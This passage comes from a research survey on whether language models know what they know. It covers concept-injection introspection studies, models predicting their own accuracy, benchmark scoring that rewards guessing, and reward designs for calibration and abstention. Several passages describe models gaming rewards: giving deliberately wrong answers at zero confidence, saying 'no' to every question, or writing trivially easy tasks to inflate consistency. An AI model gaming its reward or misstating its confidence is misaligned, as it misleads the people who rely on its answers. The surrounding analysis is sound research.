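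A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it noticed something before it mentioned the concept word, and identified the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the injection layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

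Most trials failed. In one, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the injections, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection in 54% of its usable replies but named the right concept in at most 14%. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple", whereas its mistakes should resemble the injected concept if the model could tell what it was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects something unusual and then guesses. When it guesses correctly, the injection may simply have made it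 more likely to say that word.

Injection also made Qwen agree with strange claims. At one setting, 29% of its replies said that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect its own injected thoughts more often than it agreed with either claim, so a general tendency to agree doesn't fully explain the result at that setting. At many other layers, however, it answered "yes" as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself.

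Singh and colleagues question whether even the detection is about the model's internal states. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual only when he had injected something, so a model could succeed just by noticing that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. They couldn't test the Claude models this way because outsiders have no access to those models' activations.

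Even a model that could distinguish the two might be using a very simple mechanism. Singh and colleagues imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. The program's reports could be accurate even though it represents nothing about its own states.

One study found that a model could pass an earlier test of introspection without introspecting. In that test, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, and the model learned from examples to predict the group of a new sentence. A simple classifier that received only a representation of the input words did at least as well. The groups reflected properties of the sentences that any reader could have used to predict the group.

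If Lindsey's result holds, a model's report about itself can depend on its internal state without the model inferring that state from the text. An accurate answer to a question such as "what are you thinking about?" would not be enough to show this. But noticing an injected concept is very different from noticing that one doesn't know the capital of Finland, and no experiment has linked the two abilities.

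### What vision models know about their weaknesses

In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked models to predict their accuracy on whole kinds of task instead of single questions. They tested 27 open and 6 commercial vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The commercial models, which included GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, had reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. Before each model answered any test questions, Kim and Moon showed it two examples of a task, such as counting objects or reading charts, and asked what percentage of such questions it would get right.

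On average, the open models predicted they would get 84% right and got 72%. Their predictions identified which of two tasks was harder for them only 52% of the time, with pairs weighted by the difference in accuracy. The average results of other models identified it 94% of the time. An observer who knew only how other models had done could therefore predict which tasks a model would find harder far better than the model itself could.

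A model could still know something about itself that those averages miss. To find out, Kim and Moon removed the part of its accuracy and of its predictions that followed the other models' average accuracy:

accuracy on a task = a + b × other models' average + e

predicted accuracy on a task = a′ + b′ × other models' average + d

Here e is how much better the model did than its fitted line suggests, and d is how much better it expected to do. The correlation between d and e across 11 kinds of task measures how well the model knows its own particular strengths and weaknesses. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, three of the tasks look like this:

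| Task | Accuracy | Other models | e | Predicted | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 81% | 72% | +6 | 98% | +13 |
| Finding small details | 76% | 66% | +8 | 82% | −4 |
| Maths with diagrams | 52% | 57% | −5 | 82% | −6 |

The model correctly predicted that it would be relatively good at reading text and relatively bad at maths, but it didn't predict that it would be good at finding details. Over all 11 tasks, the correlation between its predicted and actual performance was 0.33.

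Kim and Moon scored several other signals in the same way. One was the average probability a model gave to its own answers on five questions of each kind, without being told which answers were right.

| Signal | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's predictions before solving | 0.12 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves | −0.01 |
| Confidence stated after each answer | 0.13 |
| Model's answer probabilities | 0.26 |
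| Other models' answer probabilities | −0.01 |

The models' predictions may reflect some self-knowledge, but they could have beaten other models' predictions by chance. The answer probabilities are better evidence because they followed each model's particular strengths, while other models' probabilities on the same questions did not. With all the questions of each kind instead of five, the correlation reached 0.78 for GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model whose stated predictions had a correlation of −0.03.

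### Training models to predict their weaknesses

Kim and Moon also fine-tuned three open models to predict their own accuracy and tested them on kinds of task not used in training. To distinguish self-knowledge from what a model could learn from any model's results, they trained a second version of each on a different model's accuracy. In the table, overconfidence is in percentage points, and the last three columns give the share of task pairs in which the model correctly chose the one it would do better on.

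| Model | Overconfidence: untrained | Own results | Another's results | Correct choices: untrained | Own results | Another's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.6 | 2.3 | −7.5 | 48% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 12.8 | −0.9 | −9.1 | 57% | 48% | 63% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 14.8 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 50% | 68% | 52% |

Training each model on its own results almost eliminated its overconfidence, even on unfamiliar kinds of task. When a model was trained on another model's results instead, its predictions moved towards the other model's level of accuracy. The models had learned roughly how good they were in general, which an observer could also have learned from their results.

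The models hadn't learned which tasks were hard for them. Choosing by other models' average results was correct in 94% to 96% of the same pairs. For two of the three models, training on another model's results led to better choices than training on their own. GLM-4.6V-Flash did seem to know more about its particular strengths after training on its own results, with a correlation of 0.36, but training on another model's results gave a higher correlation of 0.40.

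The training still made the predictions more useful. Kim and Moon calculated how well each model would do if it handed a stronger system the tasks it expected to do worst on. On a scale where random order scores 0 and the ideal order scores 1, training on their own results raised the three models' average from 0.10 to 0.59. Ordering the tasks by the other models' average results would have scored higher still.

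The answer probabilities therefore contain information about a model that other models' results don't. Whether this amounts to privileged access depends on what the observer can see. Someone who reads only the text of the answers doesn't have the probabilities, but anyone who also receives the probabilities can average them as Kim and Moon did. An observer could also mark a few of the model's answers to each kind of question. When Kim and Moon gave models 15 of their own marked answers per task, the models' predictions became about as accurate as repeating the share that had been right.

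The models' stated confidence after answering contained little of the information in their probabilities, so they apparently couldn't put that information into words, or at least didn't when asked. These results also don't show that a model has information beyond what an observer could get from its answers and probabilities. One could test this by predicting a model's accuracy from its answers, their probabilities and its past results, then checking whether adding its stated confidence improves the prediction.

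## Why models guess, and whether self-assessment can be taught

A model whose answer probabilities contain information about its errors could decline the questions it will probably get wrong. Whether it should depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and abstaining earns 0. A reasoner whose chance of being right is p can expect this from answering:

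expected score = p − (1 − p) × c

This is above 0, and so better than abstaining, when:

p > c / (1 + c)

If wrong answers carry no penalty (c = 0), the threshold is 0 and the reasoner should answer everything. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns (c = 1), the threshold is 50%, as it was for the models that accepted or declined contracts. If it loses three times as many (c = 3), the threshold is 75%. The table shows the expected score for answering.

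| Chance of being right | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |

Finding p is a matter of monitoring, and comparing it with the threshold is a matter of control.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this rule to explain why models state plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

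The first part of their argument is about a model that has only learned to predict text. Such a model will produce some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Any model that generates statements can also serve as a classifier, by treating the statements it finds probable as true. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the two kinds of error are related roughly like this:

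share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × error rate at telling true statements from false ones

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The second part of the argument explains why fine-tuning doesn't teach a model to avoid these errors by replying "I don't know". Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so c, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 0. Suppose models A and B both know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others. If A declines to answer those 30 and B guesses, A scores 70 and B scores 76 on average. With c = 1, A would still score 70, but B would average 76 − 24 = 52. Developers who choose between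 versions of a model by test score will therefore prefer B under the usual scoring.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

They propose stating the threshold t in the instructions of existing benchmarks and subtracting t / (1 − t) points for each error, which is the rule above solved for c. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives a penalty of 9. (The paper pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) They doubt that more specialised hallucination tests would help, because a model that abstains would still score lower on all the other benchmarks.

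### Objections to the scoring argument

The survey of benchmarks shows how people grade finished models, which isn't necessarily how developers train them. But training for reasoning often uses the same reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and AbstentionBench found that abstention fell in a training stage of this kind. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small model with such a reward and then tested it on six other sets of questions. Its accuracy there hardly changed, but its expected calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46, which modestly supports the argument. On the kind of question it had trained on, the error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, probably because the model was now right more often, so its confidence was more often justified.

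A second objection is that the usual scoring rewards answering rather than confidence. If the grader looks only at the answer, a guess labeled "20% sure" gets the same score as the same guess stated as fact. The argument therefore does more to explain why models seldom abstain than why they overstate their confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument about guessing but also names other causes of overconfidence. Fine-tuning can sharpen a model's probabilities, and training on human feedback can reward confident replies whether or not they are right.

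A penalty for errors wouldn't be enough by itself either. DeepSeek-V3 guessed at the birthday even though it was instructed not to, so guessing seems to be a habit that persists when the rules change. Training with a penalty might break the habit, but if nothing in the model distinguishes its errors from its successes, it can only learn to answer everything or nothing.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") are crude. Some errors do more harm than others, and a model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question. The ideal penalty for an error would depend on the user, since a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong quiz answer. The researchers consider tailoring penalties this way impractical and accept thresholds that may be arbitrary, as long as the instructions state them.

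### A benchmark with c = 1

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a benchmark that does penalise errors. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Their 6,000 questions covered 42 subjects, from law to software engineering, and had short, exact answers. The models couldn't search for information, and the instructions said that abstaining was better than getting the answer wrong. The main score sets c = 1:

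score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

They also report a hallucination rate, which is a model's wrong answers divided by the total of its wrong answers, partly right answers and declined questions.

Only 3 of the 36 models in the original test scored above 0, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%. But GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly and scored about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and came first with a score of 4.8.

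Current models do much better. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores. The rise since 2025 therefore probably understates the improvement. Some of the improvement comes from models knowing more, since the highest accuracy is now 68%.

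Fable 5.1 achieved that accuracy but comes only third on the main score. We can work out the reason from the published figures. The table also shows what the two models would score under other penalties if their answers didn't change.

| Model | Right | Wrong | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |

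Fable gave wrong answers to about two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right, while Carbon gave wrong answers to only 11% of the ones it didn't get right. Under ordinary scoring, Fable would look better.

Errors of this kind now count in at least one general ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this benchmark makes up 10% of the company's overall index, and avoiding hallucinations makes up another 5%, which a model could get in full by declining every question.

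### Why a high abstention rate proves little

Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. It could choose 40 to decline in very different ways.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Share of its answers that are right | Hallucination rate | Score with c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 60% | 100% | 20 |
| Declines 40 at random | 36 | 24 | 60% | 38% | 12 |
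| Declines the 40 it would get wrong | 60 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 60 |

Declining to answer questions at random takes no self-knowledge, yet it cuts the hallucination rate from 100% to 38%. The remaining answers are no more reliable than before, and the score falls. To tell whether a model abstains on the right questions, evaluators need to know what it would have answered on those it declined, or at least whether the answers it does give have become more accurate.

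Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26% in the 2025 test, but its answers were no more reliable than GPT-5's. It got 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, so roughly 42% of its answers were right, against 44% for GPT-5. Haiku probably didn't decline at random, though. It knew much less than GPT-5, and a smaller share of its answers would probably have been right if it had attempted every question.

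Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the current version, 4%. But its score isn't among the top three, and with so few errors, that's possible only if it got fewer than half of the questions right.

### Fine-tuning on marked answers

Researchers who try to teach self-assessment often start by having a model answer questions and grading its answers, as Kadavath and colleagues did to train P(IK). *R-Tuning* (2023) sorted training questions by whether the model already knew the answers. It added an expression of uncertainty to the answers the model didn't know, then fine-tuned the model on both groups. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this made the model's confidence better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The model also declined questions in kinds of tasks it hadn't been trained on.

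*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) trained models to judge answers they had already given. Training on about a thousand answers marked right or wrong was enough to beat methods that involved no training, and the benefit carried over to new subjects. In their work on capability self-assessment, Yang and colleagues point out that neither Kadavath's nor Kapoor's group compared how well the models solved problems before and after the training.

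### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues kept the usual reward for a right answer but also had the model state its confidence q, and subtracted the squared error used in the Brier score. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = y − (q − y)²

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the model's chance of being right is p, then on average it receives:

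expected reward = p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best to choose the answer most likely to be right and to state the actual chance that it is right.

With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. Keeping the correctness reward but replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic penalty causes a similar problem. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated with 50% confidence, would receive an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence would receive 0.

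The reward doesn't set a confidence threshold for abstaining. A user can instead compare the model's stated confidence with c / (1 + c), where c is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one.

Damani and colleagues call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model often lacked the facts it needed. The table compares the original model, a version trained only for right answers, and a version trained with RLCR. The last three columns are averages over six other question sets.

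| Training | Right | AUROC | Calibration error | New sets: right | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

A general fall in confidence would have left AUROC unchanged, so it can't explain the whole gain. Discrimination improved almost as much on the new sets as on the familiar questions, and accuracy didn't suffer. Calibration carried over less well, and an error of 0.21 is still large. On new kinds of question, the model's confidences in contradictory answers also sometimes added up to more than 100%.

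Even without RLCR, the probabilities of a model's answer tokens held some information about whether its answers were right. For the model trained only for right answers, these probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.72 on the familiar questions, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence, but only 0.60 on the new sets. RLCR may therefore have partly taught the model to put into words what its probabilities already contained, though that can't explain the whole gain on unfamiliar questions.

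Training on maths gave a less favourable result. RLCR's AUROC was 0.67 on maths problems and 0.60 on other subjects, while a separate model trained to judge the answers reached 0.78 and 0.55. First training the model on 500 worked examples of doubt raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 on maths and 0.66 on other subjects. But accuracy on the other subjects fell to 43.8%, from the original model's 47.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect the examples caused the model to lose some of its earlier knowledge.

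Asking the model to examine its uncertainty was much less effective than changing the reward. It lowered the calibration error of the model trained only for right answers from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Rewarding consistent judgements

In KnowRL, Kale and Dhami used no marked answers at all. A model writes tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges each task eight times. The reward is the share of those judgements that agree with the majority:

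reward = judgements in the majority / 8

Judgements can be consistent but wrong, because a model that called every task feasible would get the full reward each time, whatever it could do. During training, Kale and Dhami noticed that the models had begun to write very simple or very complicated tasks, on which agreement was easy, so they added filters to remove them.

After 30 rounds of KnowRL training, Llama 3.1 8B confirmed its own earlier classification of a task 43% of the time, up from 34%, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so 48% of the time, up from 39%. The 28% gain the paper reports for Llama is relative to its starting value. This test measures consistency. On the other test, SelfAware, a model can get an F1 similar to that of the trained models by calling every question unanswerable. Neither test checks whether the models could do the tasks they called feasible, or whether training made them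 worse at solving problems. The results therefore show that KnowRL made the models more consistent, but not that it improved discrimination.

### Rewarding accurate claims to know

Park and colleagues' method, ESMA, asks a model a trivia question and, in a separate session, whether it knows the answer. The model is rewarded with one point for a right answer and another if its "yes" or "no" matches whether it answered correctly. If its chance of being right is p, it can expect 2p points in total from saying "yes" and 1 point from saying "no", so it should say "yes" when p is above 50%. Rewarding only the match would have encouraged the model to give wrong answers on purpose and say "no" every time.

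Ordinary reward training adjusts a model according to one piece of output at a time, which is awkward when the reward depends on two separate sessions. Park and colleagues instead make many copies of the model, each with small random changes to its weights. They score each copy, shift the model towards the changes that scored well, and repeat the process.

| Model | d′ (type 2) before | After | Said "yes" before | After | Right before | After |
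|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 54% | 38% | 43% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 18% | 51% | 36% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 36% | 68% | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 19% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Llama3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 15% | 58% | 54% | 56% |

Discrimination improved in all five models, and four of them claimed to know more answers than before. The smallest models' discrimination ended up about as good as that of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no such training. Park and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to other question sets, other languages, and invented facts that they had taught a model before the ESMA training.

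The rise in accuracy may not reflect new knowledge. Before training, the 3B version of Qwen got fewer questions right than the 1.5B version, which suggests that it was losing marks for something other than ignorance, such as the form of its answers. ESMA may have corrected that problem. Still, there is no sign that these models lost much ability as their self-assessment improved.

### Learning when to delegate

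Training a model to judge whether it can solve problems can destroy its ability to solve them. For each of six small models, Yang and colleagues labelled problems "solve" or "delegate" according to that model's own results. They then compared two ways of teaching the models to predict the label before attempting a problem. The first fine-tuned them on the labels alone. The second let them write a short analysis and a decision, with a reward of +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't.

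After fine-tuning on bare labels, the models kept on average 34% of their original performance on maths and 20% on science. Having practised single-word replies, they could no longer solve many of the problems labelled as ones they could solve. Models trained with the reward kept about 100% on both subjects, and those fine-tuned on an explanation followed by the label kept 83% to 91%.

Yang and colleagues retested every model after training to compare its decisions with what it could do at that point. The table gives the combined F1 score for three of the six models.

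| Model | Maths before | After reward training | Science before | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Qwen3-4B's results show why matching the overall rate isn't enough. After fine-tuning on explanations from a stronger model, it chose to solve 82.4% of the maths problems and could solve 81.8%. These rates nearly matched, but only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, fewer than if it had always chosen to solve. The version trained with the reward made the right decision 87.8% of the time, so it had learned something about which problems it could solve.

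Fine-tuning can also preserve ability if one limits how much it changes the model or mixes ordinary problems into the training data. On maths, such methods kept at least 97% of Qwen3-4B's performance, but their F1 scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.75, while reward training scored 0.85 in the same comparison. Yang and colleagues also report that the decisions carried over to other subjects and datasets. These gains could also come from learning which problems are hard for every model.

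### Training people with feedback

In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people up to 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements each, with detailed feedback after every session. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result.

Such quick learning would make sense if people mainly discovered that their "90%" should have been "75%". They could make that correction after one good look at their record, and further sessions would add little. The right correction also depends on how hard the questions are, so it would probably work less well on other tasks. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks, but not at all to two others. Similarly, RLCR's calibration got worse on new sets of questions, while its discrimination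 held up.

People who forecast for a living can be very well calibrated. Murphy and Winkler found in the 1970s that when US weather forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time. These forecasters make similar predictions every day and soon learn what happened. Few people get such regular feedback on whether they know something or can solve a problem.

Better discrimination seems to need more than a record of past errors. In a forecasting tournament on world politics, Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned some participants to short training in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Their forecasts became better calibrated and also distinguished better between events that happened and events that didn't. In a later analysis of four years of the tournament, less than an hour of training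 improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. But the participants had learned to make better predictions, and may have been no better than before at judging a prediction they had already made.
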